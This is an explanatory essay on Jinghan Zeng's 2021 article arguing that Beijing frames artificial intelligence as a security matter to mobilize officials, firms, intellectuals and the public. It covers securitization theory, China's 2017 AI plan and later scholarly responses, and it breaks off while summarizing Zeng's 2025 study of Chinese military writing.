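# Jinghan Zeng's "Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China" (2021)

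## Securitization theory and China's AI policy before 2021

Jinghan Zeng is a political scientist who studies China's domestic politics and foreign policy. He was Professor of China and International Studies at Lancaster University, in England, when the *Chinese Journal of International Politics* published his article *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* in 2021. Zeng argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, and that this habit could harm the AI industry Beijing wants to build.

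Zeng's argument uses securitization theory, which European scholars developed with European politics in mind. It also relies on his description of the Chinese state in two earlier articles on AI.

### The theory

Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, began developing securitization theory in the late 1980s, when specialists were arguing about how much the study of security should cover. If pollution and migration could count as security issues alongside tanks and missiles, it was hard to say what could not. Wæver focused on the form of the claim, whatever its subject. In his theory, an issue becomes a security issue when someone treats it as one and persuades others to accept this. Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full framework in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Other scholars call the group around Buzan and Wæver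 the Copenhagen School.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of the same process in the United States, defines the framework's five main parts. The securitizing actor presents an issue as a threat. The referent object is the thing that supposedly needs protection, such as a nation, a ruling party or humanity. An existential threat is one that the actor describes as endangering the referent object's survival. The audience accepts or rejects the claim. Extraordinary measures are steps, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that ordinary politics would not allow but that the audience's acceptance makes possible.

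Securitization theory draws on the philosopher of language J. L. Austin's observation that people use speech to do things as well as to describe them. Someone who says "I promise" in the right circumstances makes a promise by saying it. Wæver proposes that "this is a matter of national security" works similarly. A minister who says it is claiming a right to deal with the matter by special means.

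The US response to terrorism after 11 September 2001 is an example of securitization. The government told its citizens and allies that terrorists threatened the country and the civilized world, and it gained support for wars abroad and mass surveillance at home. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introductory essay on the theory, compares this with traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorists do but which societies accept as a fact of life.

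The US government made a securitizing move by speaking this way. In Léonard and Kaunert's summary of the Copenhagen School's account, an issue becomes a security issue only once the audience accepts such a move. Scholars still disagree about how much acceptance is needed, and about whether a government must also carry out the measures or only win enough support to do so. In *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), Juha Vuori treats success as a matter of degree, since no political speech convinces everybody. He also distinguishes a move's success from that of the policy that follows. The war on terror, for example, won over allies, competitors and even some enemies of the United States, but the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then went much less well.

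Calling an issue securitized describes how people have come to treat it and does not settle whether the danger is real. A government can securitize a real danger, an inflated one or an invented one. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a successful securitization does not show that a state's survival is at stake. It does not show that the danger is false either, so when Zeng writes that Beijing is securitizing AI, he is not saying that China has nothing to fear from American sanctions, or that its leaders are bluffing.

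However, the theory comes with a preference for handling issues through ordinary politics. Wæver recommended "less security, more politics" because he thought security talk tends to shut down argument, and he called the return of issues to ordinary bargaining "desecuritization". Anyone who uses the theory also takes on some of his suspicion of security talk, and Zeng's warning about Chinese AI is consistent with that suspicion.

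### A party that seems to need no permission

Securitization theory is difficult to apply to China. It explains well enough why an elected government would present an issue as a security threat, because such a government wants to break rules that normally bind it and needs parliament or the voters to let it. But the Chinese Communist Party controls the legislature, the courts and the press, so it is unclear whose acceptance it needs or which rules it would need permission to break.

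Vuori (2008), in *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation*, reworked the theory for non-democratic systems, using Chinese politics as his illustration. He distinguishes five uses of security claims, only one of which is to win permission to break rules, and sets them out again in the 2024 book. Officials or protest movements may use a security claim to try to put an issue on decision-makers' agenda. A leader may use one to legitimate something he is about to do, which is the case the Copenhagen School chiefly had in mind, or to justify something he has already done. People may also use security claims to deter an opponent, and superiors may use them to help control subordinates.

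For Vuori, the audience for each use of securitization must be whoever can give the speaker what they want. A speaker who wants an issue on the agenda must persuade decision-makers, while one who wants obedience must reach the people below them. The audience may not include the general public at all.

Vuori also deals with the missing rules. He argues that everything is political in a totalitarian system, because the state's business covers everything, but that this does not make everything a security issue. He classes today's China as post-totalitarian. Official ideology no longer has much influence on people, but it still defines what nobody may attack. The Party prefers obedience without open force and reserves harsher measures for issues that it regards as threats to its rule. China therefore has an ordinary politics from which a security claim can depart. The rulers of a one-party state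 also cannot count on being believed. One of the failed securitizations that Wæver studied took place in East Germany in 1989.

This seems a good answer to the puzzle. Its drawback is that the more things security talk can do, the easier it becomes to find examples of it. Vuori himself insists that an analyst can tell from a speaker's words what kind of act the speaker is performing, but not what effect it had on the hearers. A State Council document can therefore be evidence that Beijing made a securitizing move, but not that a mayor in Sichuan or an engineer at Baidu took any notice. Jonna Nyman, among others, has since questioned how well the theory fits China.

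### The 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, a Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in all three games. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called these matches China's "Sputnik moment". In October 2016, between the two matches, the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI and a national strategy for AI research. It published a paper on automation and the economy that December.

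These events probably sped up Beijing's AI policymaking, but they did not start it. Four central agencies had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, months before the American papers came out. More senior officials became involved in 2017, which is when Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, say China's top leaders began paying close attention to AI.

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. By 2020 China was to draw level with the leading countries and have a "core" AI industry worth more than RMB 150 billion, or about 22 billion US dollars at the time. By 2025 it was to make major breakthroughs in some parts of the technology and have a core industry worth more than RMB 400 billion. By 2030 it was to be the leading AI power, with a core industry worth more than RMB 1,000 billion.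 A separate target for AI-related industries was already RMB 1,000 billion for 2020, and nobody has drawn a clear line between the two categories.

The plan covers much more than industry. Its drafters called AI a "new engine of economic development", but they also expected it to forecast threats to public order and play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. They wanted officials to guide public opinion about AI and called for closer integration of civilian and military work. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, finds that national competitiveness and national security dominate the document, with only light emphasis on coordination among local governments, but Zeng, in both of his earlier articles, took economic growth to be the main purpose.

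### A loose slogan

The size of the targets persuaded many foreign analysts that Beijing was steering the whole country towards supremacy in AI. Zeng (2020) argues that they were wrong in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, which *Global Policy* published in 2021. He starts from fragmented authoritarianism, the view, held by China specialists for decades, that policy emerges from bargaining among central agencies and local governments rather than from a single command. Power is fragmented vertically, as the centre hands responsibilities down to provinces, cities, towns and villages, and horizontally, as agencies in Beijing divide power among themselves and sometimes compete for it. The market reforms that began in the late 1970s made what Zeng calls local states (provincial, city and lower governments) responsible for growth in their own territories, and gave them room to bend or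 ignore central instructions.

Zeng bases much of his case on the timing of provincial AI plans. Fourteen provinces announced twenty AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the State Council issued its own, and the earliest provincial plans date from 2009. All fourteen announced further plans from 2017 onward. Many of these continued the old plans under a new label so that the provinces could collect central support for work they were already doing. In Zeng's account, the central government noticed a local movement and promoted it to the national level.

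The dates are less decisive than they look, because much depends on what counts as an AI plan. Zeng's example, from Guangdong, is a plan for "intelligent manufacturing". *Can China become the AI superpower?* (Horton and Zeng, 2021), an interview for the London think tank Chatham House, also gives a rather different impression. In it, about six weeks after the date on the *Global Policy* manuscript, Zeng described the earlier provincial efforts as "minimal" and 2017 as the pivotal year.

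The provincial AI targets look like bids for attention and money, since a planner in Beijing is unlikely to have assigned such large numbers. Shanghai aimed for a core AI industry worth RMB 100 billion by 2020 and Sichuan for one worth RMB 50 billion, which together would have met the national goal. The eleven provincial-level governments that published a figure, including these two, had targets totaling RMB 344 billion, more than twice the national goal, and that total leaves out the other twenty. One widely cited estimate put the actual industry at RMB 57 billion in 2019.

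Provinces offered much the same tax breaks, rent concessions and subsidies to the same companies, and in 2018 at least eight provinces and cities held showpiece AI conferences and competed for the same famous entrepreneurs. Companies labelled ordinary products, or themselves, as AI to attract subsidies. A Deloitte report that Zeng quotes puts the share of fake AI companies at "90% or even 99%", though this seems to be more a complaint than a measured figure. Four central agencies also fought over who should run AI policy, and the 2017 plan placed its implementation office inside one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology.

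Zeng concludes that the national AI strategy was a slogan that the central government deliberately kept vague so that everyone could find their own interests in it. China's leaders could have intervened more, but they wanted growth above all and had learned from the Mao era that central planning does not deliver it.

Later work by Wu (2025) in the *Harvard National Security Journal* supports the general picture. It finds that Chinese local governments have been pivotal in carrying out and experimenting with AI policy, even though authority is more centralized in China than in the United States. Bartley thinks that central authorities have tightened their control over strategic technologies since 2022, after the period Zeng covers, and that a hybrid model now describes China better.

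Zeng overreaches in one place, when he calls global geopolitics "largely irrelevant" to how AI policy unfolds. In the same article, he quotes Xi Jinping on keeping core AI technologies "firmly in our own hands" and concedes that Xi was thinking about great-power competition. The leaders who set national priorities plainly care about rivalry with the United States, even if a provincial official seeking subsidies may not.

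### A gamble with legitimacy

Zeng (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance*, published in *International Affairs*, writes that the Party wants AI partly to improve administration and partly to strengthen control. Guangzhou used facial recognition and automated approval to cut the wait for a business licence from three days to ten minutes. Control is harder because the state is fragmented. China has the world's largest network of surveillance cameras, but different departments own them, use incompatible standards and are reluctant to share footage. Dozens of cameras belonging to different bodies may watch the same street. Officials hope AI will connect these systems and make the state less fragmented, although that fragmented state is also the one developing the technology.

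Zeng argues that better surveillance alone cannot keep the Party in power. Its legitimacy depends on economic growth, social stability and ideology, all of which are at stake in the development of AI. A successful AI industry would help the slowing economy, but a failed one would waste public money. Zeng cites a McKinsey estimate that automation could push up to 100 million Chinese workers into new occupations by 2030, and the disruption will come sooner if the government speeds up the change. On ideology, very advanced AI might one day vindicate communism by making central planning efficient and goods abundant. Zeng admits that this is remote, but he regards AI as a potential "game changer" for the Party's ideological legitimacy and thinks that even talking about such a future has some propaganda value.

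The same article shows that the central government still has considerable power. The Party has committees inside most large internet companies, and no company can withstand the consequences of refusing a request from the state. Companies also compete for official favour. The Ministry of Science and Technology appointed a "national AI team" and assigned its members fields to lead, including self-driving cars for Baidu and smart cities for Alibaba. Ten more companies had joined by 2019.

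Even so, the two articles leave a problem unresolved. The Party has staked part of its claim to rule on AI, but it relies on provincial officials, entrepreneurs and researchers who have their own goals. Subsidies and prestige motivate them, as the provincial targets show, but do not steer them in any particular direction, and some of the money goes to companies with little or no AI. A slogan vague enough to suit everybody does not steer them either. Zeng's 2021 article proposes that the central government, which has little control over the details, gets others to do what it wants partly through talk of security.

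## The 2021 article: how and why Beijing made AI a security matter

In an article published online in August 2021, Zeng argues that Beijing securitizes AI to mobilize local states, market actors, intellectuals and the general public. He attributes the spread of security talk in Chinese AI politics to China's long-standing anxiety about its technology, the Party's need to protect its rule, and growing tensions between great powers. He thinks this talk helps to convince people inside China but could also turn AI policy inward and damage both the industry and the country's hopes of leading the world.

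Zeng makes these claims cautiously. He writes in his abstract that AI "is becoming" a security matter, describing a process still under way in 2021, and that the trend "could" undermine China's goals.

Zeng studies what Chinese officials say about AI. The abstract calls this material only "the official Chinese AI discourse", without listing documents or dates. Likely candidates are the 2017 AI plan and Xi Jinping's remarks about keeping core AI technologies in Chinese hands. Zeng's companion article on AI innovation quotes those remarks, in which Xi also called AI an "important strategic handhold" in global competition over science and technology.

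Official texts are good evidence of how a government describes AI but weaker evidence of its motives, which Zeng's thesis also tries to explain. Leaders who sincerely feared American technology would write many of the same sentences as leaders who wanted to spur provincial officials to act. Both motives are probably present. The way Beijing issued the 2017 plan gives some support to Zeng's emphasis on mobilization. A government that wanted only to prepare against a threat could have done so quietly, but the State Council addressed the plan to provincial governments and ministries and made it public twelve days after completing it.

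### The 2017 plan in Zeng's terms

In Zeng's account, the central government is the securitizing actor. His three reasons imply two referent objects: the nation, which may fall behind its rivals, and the Party's rule, which unrest or economic failure may weaken. Three passages of the 2017 plan illustrate this. The quotations come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy. The labels illustrate the theory and are not Zeng's own reading.

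The drafters discuss international competition before the economy, calling AI "a new focus of international competition". They write that the major developed countries are using AI to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security, and are "trying to seize the initiative". They say China's position has become "more complex", so it must raise AI to "the national strategic level". Here the State Council is the securitizing actor, China's security and competitiveness are the referent objects, foreign governments are the source of the threat, and a national strategy is the proposed measure. The drafters present China as reacting to others who moved first, which was partly true, given the American reports of 2016.

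In a later passage, the drafters admit that "there is still a gap" between China and the developed countries. They list what China is missing, including original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and say it has far too few top researchers. This was a fair description of Chinese AI in 2017. The referent object is again national competitiveness, but the threat is now China's own backwardness, for which no foreigner is to blame.

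The third passage comes under the principle "Open-Source and Open". The drafters call for military and civilian researchers to share resources and use each other's results, in a "highly efficient new pattern of civil-military integration". They don't link this measure to any threat. In the next sentence, they call for China to take an active part in global AI research. A foreign university considering a joint laboratory would probably find this combination odd, though a Chinese official might not.

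None of the three passages meets the Copenhagen School's strict standard of an existential threat and extraordinary measures. The phrase "more complex" falls far short of describing an existential threat, and national strategies are a normal part of Chinese industrial policy. The passages fit better with Vuori's broader account, in which superiors can also use security claims to help control subordinates. Taken alone, the plan supports a weak form of Zeng's thesis, in which its drafters added security to a list of reasons for an industrial program.

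In most of the 2017 plan, the danger is that China will not have enough AI, whereas a government that securitizes migration or terrorism presents the issue itself as the danger. But the drafters also warn that AI may disrupt employment, violate privacy and affect social stability, and they want it to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". Elsewhere they treat it as a security tool that can detect changes in "group cognition". These three ways of treating AI as a security matter lead to different policies. Fear of falling behind is a reason to build faster, while fear of what AI may do to society is a reason to hold companies back. Zeng's claim about mobilization depends mainly on the fear of falling behind, since warning people that a technology is dangerous is unlikely to make them invest in it.

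### Four audiences

Beijing uses the loose slogans discussed in Zeng's companion article to influence people it cannot simply command, and it can use security language in a similar way.

Forsyth's *Book Review*, a review of Zeng's later book for a US Air Force journal, objects that securitization is by definition the act of a centralized, unified national government, while the state Zeng describes is decentralized and rather chaotic. In the theory, however, the speaker needs only enough authority to be heard, not full control over the listeners. A central government with limited control over its provinces has more reason to persuade them than one whose orders they always follow. A bigger problem for Zeng is that the center is itself divided, with several agencies competing to run AI policy. Treating "the central government" as a single speaker works for a State Council plan or a speech by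 Xi, but less well for the ministries underneath.

In the abstract, Zeng names the four audiences but does not describe how each responded. His other work and some documents from the period partly show how they did.

Beijing wants local governments to put money, land and attention into AI. The wave of provincial plans after July 2017 suggests that they did, and some local officials also adopted the security language. One example is the port city of Tianjin, which drafted its *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology* partly to meet the requirements of the national plan. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated it into English. Tianjin's officials began the plan by declaring that military-civil fusion in intelligent technology was the point where innovation-led growth met the building of a strong military.

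Zeng warns against taking such documents at face value, even though this looks like an audience accepting a security claim. He calls enthusiastic local responses to AI slogans "often a political performance". Bartley likewise thinks that local governments took the national plan's stress on security and competitiveness as a guide to what Beijing would permit, and pursued their own interests within those limits. He cites Khanal and colleagues (2024), who found that local governments put AI's economic potential ahead of Beijing's concern with security and defense.

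Beijing may not care whether a mayor is really worried about the United States, as long as the mayor builds the AI park. But if the mayor builds it for the subsidy, it is unclear what the security talk added. Perhaps it protected officials from blame, since wasting public money on a national priority probably gets them in less trouble than wasting it on an ordinary industrial estate. The security talk would then have had a real effect, but not by persuading officials that the nation is in danger.

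Beijing wants market actors to invest and cooperate, including in areas such as advanced chips where profits may be many years away. In Horton and Zeng, the Chatham House interview of January 2021, Zeng said that the 2017 announcement had encouraged Chinese capital markets to invest in AI. But investment in Chinese AI fell in 2019, which he attributed largely to doubts about whether the products would sell. Investors still cared about returns, whatever they thought about national security. When companies cannot safely refuse to cooperate, their cooperation is also poor evidence that they have been convinced.

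In official Chinese usage, "intellectuals" includes scientists, engineers and teachers as well as writers. Beijing presumably wants research from some of them and supportive arguments from others. The drafters of the 2017 plan complained that the supply of top AI talent was "far from meeting demand". It is hard to tell whether this group is responding to security talk, because researchers have plenty of other reasons to work on AI when the state is paying for it.

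The general public has to live with the surveillance and the lost jobs. In Horton and Zeng's interview, Zeng said the government promotes good news about AI, such as police fighting child trafficking with software that generates a picture of how a missing child might look five years later. Officials constantly stress convenience and security and rarely mention privacy. Zeng thought this had met little resistance. People did worry about abuse of their data, but by companies rather than the government.

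This is decent evidence that the public accepted AI, but the message people accepted was different from the one in the 2017 plan. A story about finding kidnapped children makes people feel that AI will keep them safe, not that China will be in danger if American AI is better. "Securitization" may therefore cover two rather different campaigns, one to reassure the public and another, aimed mainly at officials and companies, about foreign rivalry.

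### Why talk of security comes easily

Zeng's 2022 book, *Artificial intelligence with Chinese characteristics*, devotes a chapter to the securitization of AI. In that version of the argument, Beijing appeals to historical traumas such as the "century of humiliation" as well as to present fears about the United States. The "century of humiliation" is the usual Chinese name for the period from the start of the First Opium War in 1839 to the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. Foreign powers repeatedly defeated China in those years and occupied parts of it. Chinese schoolchildren learn that this happened partly because the country had fallen behind in technology, so a warning about falling behind in AI needs little explanation.

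The same history is also a reason to see AI as an opportunity. According to the Leiden Asia Centre (2025), the Chinese government regards the digital revolution that AI is driving as "a major historical opportunity for the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". "Rejuvenation" here means the return of China's strength and wealth under the Party's leadership. The government used both ideas in its 2017 plan, listing the ways in which China lagged and soon afterwards describing AI as a historic opportunity that the country must "firmly seize".

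Regime security is a separate concern. Because AI can affect the Party's legitimacy, Chinese leaders would have reason to treat it as a security matter even if the United States had no AI industry. In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) again distinguishes China's fear of losing ground to American AI from its fear that a chatbot might undermine the Party's ideology and rule.

The memory of humiliation and the Party's wish to survive are both old, so they cannot explain why security talk about AI grew when it did. Zeng calls the historical anxieties and the needs of the regime "conducive" to a security discourse, and says that great power competition "also fuelled" it. This wording allows for a reading in which the anxieties and needs are background conditions and competition helps explain the timing.

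Chinese officials could point to plenty of competition from the United States. Donald Trump signed an order establishing the American AI Initiative in early 2019, and in October of that year Washington restricted exports to several leading Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime and Megvii. Officials who warned about depending on foreign technology could then cite those restrictions as a recent example.

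American sanctions helped make the memories Beijing chose to invoke persuasive, which Beijing could not have done by itself. This makes Zeng's explanation more plausible, but also harder to separate from the main alternative, which is that Chinese leaders talked more about security because their country had become less secure.

### Growth as the end, security as the means

Seven months before the article came out, Zeng appeared to hold a different view. He told Chatham House that China wanted to become an AI superpower for "primarily economic" reasons (Horton and Zeng). He said the government usually produces growth by mobilizing domestic actors with high-profile announcements and ambitious targets. He allowed that international competition might also be "driving China's approach", but only as one element.

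The two views are compatible if growth is the goal and security talk is one way to pursue it. The 2017 plan is consistent with this, since its drafters put international rivalry ahead of the economy when explaining why AI mattered but set numerical targets only for the size of industries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, calls the years from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, which suggests rapid growth rather than a security clampdown.

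In Zeng's account, however, the Party wants growth partly because growth supports its claim to rule, so regime security is part of the economic motive too. This makes his position more coherent but harder to test, since almost any AI policy Beijing might adopt would serve either growth or the regime.

Cases in which security talk hinders growth could help show whether Beijing uses it only as a tool. If it does, we would expect Beijing to tone it down once it starts to deter investment. If Beijing keeps it up despite serious economic harm, its leaders probably value security for its own sake or have lost control of a campaign they began for other reasons.

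### The cost

Zeng warns that securitization could send China in an "inward-looking, techno-nationalistic direction". Techno-nationalism is the practice of treating national control of technology as a condition of national power and safety. The abstract contains the beginning and the end of the argument: security talk convinces people at home, and China's AI industry and ambitions may suffer. The 2022 book fills in much of the middle, where the United States and its allies start to treat their relationship with China, previously mostly about trade, as a security matter in turn. With the inward turn included, the steps are roughly these:

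1. Beijing presents AI as a matter of national security, and officials, companies and citizens respond.
2. Policy turns inward, as Chinese decision-makers come to prefer domestic technology and distrust foreign partners.
3. Foreign governments notice the language and the policy, and begin to treat Chinese AI as a threat.
4. They put limits on business with Chinese AI companies.
5. Investors, entrepreneurs and talented researchers stay away from Chinese AI.
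6. The industry loses money, people and markets, and China's bid for leadership suffers.

The chain can also reinforce itself, because foreign restrictions increase the great power tension that first encouraged security talk, giving Beijing more reason to talk about security. International relations scholars call this kind of spiral a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe, and both escalate.

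Zeng had already made part of the argument in Horton and Zeng's interview. He said that China's open ambition in AI had alarmed its competitors, especially in the United States and Europe, and that its "nationalistic tone" was unhelpful to its progress. He did not expect Western countries to import Chinese systems for governing, partly because of security concerns like those about Huawei's 5G equipment. He did not use the concept of securitization, and the argument may not depend on it, since a rival's open ambition and nationalistic tone can cause alarm even if the rival does not claim to be in danger.

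Zeng also suggested that China might fall short for reasons other than security talk. State-led innovation risks waste, and Chinese AI companies had produced few real innovations that the market valued.

The second step was still a prediction in 2021, at least judging by the 2017 plan. Its drafters wanted open-source sharing, a leading role for the market and participation in global research. Xi's insistence on keeping core technologies under Chinese control is closer to the techno-nationalism Zeng feared, although a country can develop its own chips and still welcome foreign investment.

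The weakest part of the argument is the claim, in its third step, that Beijing's language does much to cause the alarm abroad. Foreign analysts did read the plan closely. The Diplomat's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), published the month the plan was released, drew attention to its explicit emphasis on military-civil fusion and to technologies that would probably improve China's military capabilities. But the friction it predicted concerned China's possible use of foreign advances and expertise while it built up its own base, at a time when Americans were already arguing about Chinese investment in sensitive technology. Milder wording would not have removed that worry about what China might do. Similarly, Washington's stated reason for its export restrictions of October 2019 was the restricted companies' part in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

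Beijing's choice of language could still matter through its effect abroad. In his companion article, Zeng quotes a report for the US Congress, according to which most analysts saw China's "unified, whole-of-government effort" as a distinct advantage. Congressional staffers may not know, as provincial officials do, how much to discount a slogan from Beijing. The language Beijing chose for its own officials could therefore alarm people abroad more than it prompts those officials to act.

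One episode from the same years suggests that the effect is limited. Made in China 2025 was an industrial plan that set targets for replacing foreign technology, and Bartley notes that Western observers soon linked the AI plan to it. After American complaints in 2018, Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning Made in China 2025 in public but kept many of its policies. The United States tightened restrictions on Chinese technology companies the following year. The softer language may have come too late, or foreign governments may have taken it for concealment, but there is little sign that it reassured them.

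## How scholars received the argument and how Zeng extended it, 2022 to 2025

### The book and its reviewer

In 2022, Zeng brought the securitization argument to a wider readership by making it the third chapter of his short, 125-page book, *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics*. The other two main chapters are about AI in authoritarian government and whether Chinese AI policy comes from the top or from below, so the book covers much the same ground as his three articles.

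Rogier Creemers of Leiden University reviewed Zeng's book for *The China Quarterly* in March 2023. He called it "a pioneering contribution" and thought Zeng had achieved his aim of giving later scholars a set of basic questions and paradoxes to work on. He also found Zeng convincing in arguing that AI policy is decentralized and that prosperity takes priority over geopolitical power.

Creemers objected mainly to the chapter on policymaking, writing that Zeng was "perhaps a bit too tempted" to treat top-down and bottom-up policymaking as an either/or choice. Over a longer period, large Chinese policies often develop by "call and response" between the center and the localities. The provincial AI plans, which came both before and after the national one, fit this pattern well. Creemers also saw digital policy becoming more centralized, and wondered how long Zeng's argument about decentralization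 would hold.

He had a smaller complaint that the chapter on governance needed more on private companies, which hold most of the data on Chinese citizens that could be used to train AI. Central authorities have had great difficulty obtaining that data.

Creemers summarizes the securitization chapter without objecting to it. In his summary, Beijing uses security talk to win popular support, which is narrower than Zeng's list of four audiences. But both of his criticisms of the other chapters matter here too. In Zeng's account, Beijing has to persuade partly because it cannot simply command, so a government that is gaining control should need security talk less. A dispute with a company over data would be a good test of the whole thesis, because Beijing wants something specific that the company would rather keep, and a researcher could check whether an appeal to national security made any difference.

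### Whose security?

The most serious theoretical challenge comes from Nyman (2023), whose *Towards a global security studies* questions the idea of security within securitization theory. She sets aside the question of whether the theory can be adapted to non-Western political systems. Nyman was not writing about AI or replying to Zeng. She cites an article on China's "core interests" that he co-wrote in 2015, but not his work on AI.

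Nyman argues that scholars have treated a concept of security drawn from European and American experience as universal. In this concept, security means protecting the state from mainly external and usually military threats. The Copenhagen School let many more issues count as security, but in her view it kept this Eurocentric concept, because Wæver held that "security" had to be read "through the lens of national security".

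To find out what the word means in China, she read 140 important texts dating from 1926 to 2022, mostly leaders' speeches, policy documents and laws. The earliest explicit mention of national security she found is from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping said that without economic development the country's security could not be guaranteed. Since the 1990s the Party has announced three official security concepts, each broader than the last. Xi Jinping's version, "total national security", started with eleven areas, including culture and the environment, and had grown to sixteen by the time she wrote.

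Every Chinese leader has sought to protect the party-state, meaning the Party and the system it has built, rather than a state that could continue under a different government. Every leader has also treated political opponents at home as a central danger, rather than seeing threats as mainly foreign. Since 2011, China has budgeted more for domestic security than for external defense.

Nyman's point about the party-state does little to weaken Zeng's argument, because Zeng already names regime security as one reason for Beijing's security talk. But it does make it harder to separate anxiety about technology from the needs of the regime, which Zeng lists as distinct causes, because in the texts Nyman read, national security largely means the security of the Party's rule. Deng's 1978 remark also makes it harder to treat growth as the goal and security as the means, because Chinese leaders were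 already describing growth as a condition of security when they began to use the phrase.

Her point about internal threats is harder to reconcile with his argument, because Beijing relies on foreign rivalry in its appeal to officials and companies. But she says only that threats are not *primarily* external, and Xi's concept treats foreign and domestic dangers as inseparable. The 2017 AI plan roughly fits her account, since its drafters worried about foreign competitors in one passage and social stability in another.

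One of Nyman's findings is a bigger problem for Zeng's argument, though she does not aim it at anyone in particular. She writes that under Xi, security talk has spread so far that "anything, anywhere, at any time" could count as threatening. Securitization theory depends on a contrast between security and ordinary politics. If food, culture, finance and the environment are all security matters, it is unclear what Beijing adds by calling AI one too. A provincial official already responsible for sixteen kinds of security may not feel much more urgency when AI is added. Vuori replies that post-totalitarian China still has an ordinary politics from which security claims can depart, but this is harder to sustain for the Xi years than for earlier ones.

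Nyman also makes points that could be used to defend Zeng. Chinese law obliges companies and ordinary citizens to help safeguard national security, so calling something a security issue has practical consequences even when the label is common. Mass mobilization in the name of security goes back to Mao, and by 2017 Beijing had 850,000 security volunteers. Following the political scientist Christian Sorace, Nyman adds that official language in China shapes what people do and say whether or not they believe it. On Sorace's view, if a mayor builds an AI park for the subsidy but describes it in the language of national strength, the mayor's sincerity hardly matters, though this doesn't settle whether the language caused the park to be built.

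Nyman's history also bears on Creemers's doubt about decentralization. She describes Xi centralizing power while leaders talked far more about national security. If security talk were only a substitute for command, it should have faded as the center grew stronger. Weakness at the center therefore cannot be the whole reason for the talk, and Zeng's thesis has to rely more on his other causes, the needs of the regime and foreign rivalry.

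### Threat or risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Zeng once, in the introduction to their study of the United States, among works that extend securitization theory to dangers beyond the national level. The grouping is slightly odd, since Zeng studied one government addressing its own society. Their study is useful here mainly for a distinction they adapt from research on climate policy.

In threat-based securitization, the speaker describes a direct danger to something's survival, usually from an identifiable enemy, and asks for exceptional measures such as secrecy. In risk-based securitization, the speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm, often with no enemy, and asks for precautions such as monitoring and safety margins. Both differ from ordinary politics, in which people trade one good off against another.

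Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American speech acts by government bodies, technical experts and news media, and found language about both militarization and regulation. The emphasis differed even between parts of the government, most clearly in two official documents. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, 10.67 percent of the coded passages concerned militarization and 3.34 percent concerned regulation. The commissioners referred to China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.60 percent of the coded passages concerned militarization and 20.32 percent concerned regulation.

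The Chinese case has elements of both threat and risk. The drafters of the 2017 plan came close to threat-based language when they wrote about foreign rivals, though they asked for no exceptional measures. They also wanted AI to be safe and controllable, which is a concern about risk.

Later official Chinese texts focus more on risk, at least when they discuss domestic AI. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms occur near one another in official AI documents from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. In the Chinese documents, the best-connected term was *anquan*. The terms most closely tied to it were stability, testing, rights and interests, "threateningness", and filing (registering a service with a regulator). The most influential terms in the network concerned generated content and its labelling.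 This vocabulary is mostly about regulatory inspection rather than preparation for conflict.

*Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so its prominence doesn't show that officials were thinking about national security each time. Its link with stability was fairly weak, at 0.242 on a measure that can reach 1, compared with 0.517 for the link between safety and health in the European texts. The collection also includes rules on labelling, so labels would be expected to feature heavily in it. Still, Nyman finds something similar on a much larger scale. She describes a shift under Xi from reacting to emergencies towards preventing risks.

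Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk-based securitization because it can lead back to ordinary regulation, though they admit that it can also make insecurity feel permanent. The second effect looks stronger in China. Nyman links risk prevention to more state control, since officials who must stop problems before they happen have a reason to watch everybody. Moving from threat-based to risk-based securitization would therefore not be the return to ordinary politics that Wæver recommended.

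Zeng's thesis about mobilization rests mainly on the threat-based part, the fear of falling behind. He returned to both parts in two 2025 articles.

### What Chinese military writers said about America

The first, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng 2025), appeared in *International Affairs* in March 2025. Zeng asked how Chinese specialists saw the military use of AI and what part the United States played in their thinking. He searched China's largest academic database for every article with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title and found 140 from 1988 to 2022, totaling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Their authors were mainly officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics.

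Zeng's main finding is that the United States has a central place in this discussion. Ninety of the 140 articles mention it, and Chinese authors named it more often than all other countries combined. They wrote about it both as a rival and as a model, studying its strategies, borrowing its terms and worrying about its lead. In the 1988 article, on computer systems that help commanders make decisions, Qian Xiaojiang told readers to "have some sense of urgency" because the Americans were moving quickly. Few others took up the subject until 2015. Interest then rose sharply, after the Pentagon had announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology, and after AlphaGo's victories. The most cited of the 140 articles explains how AlphaGo works and what an army might do with it.

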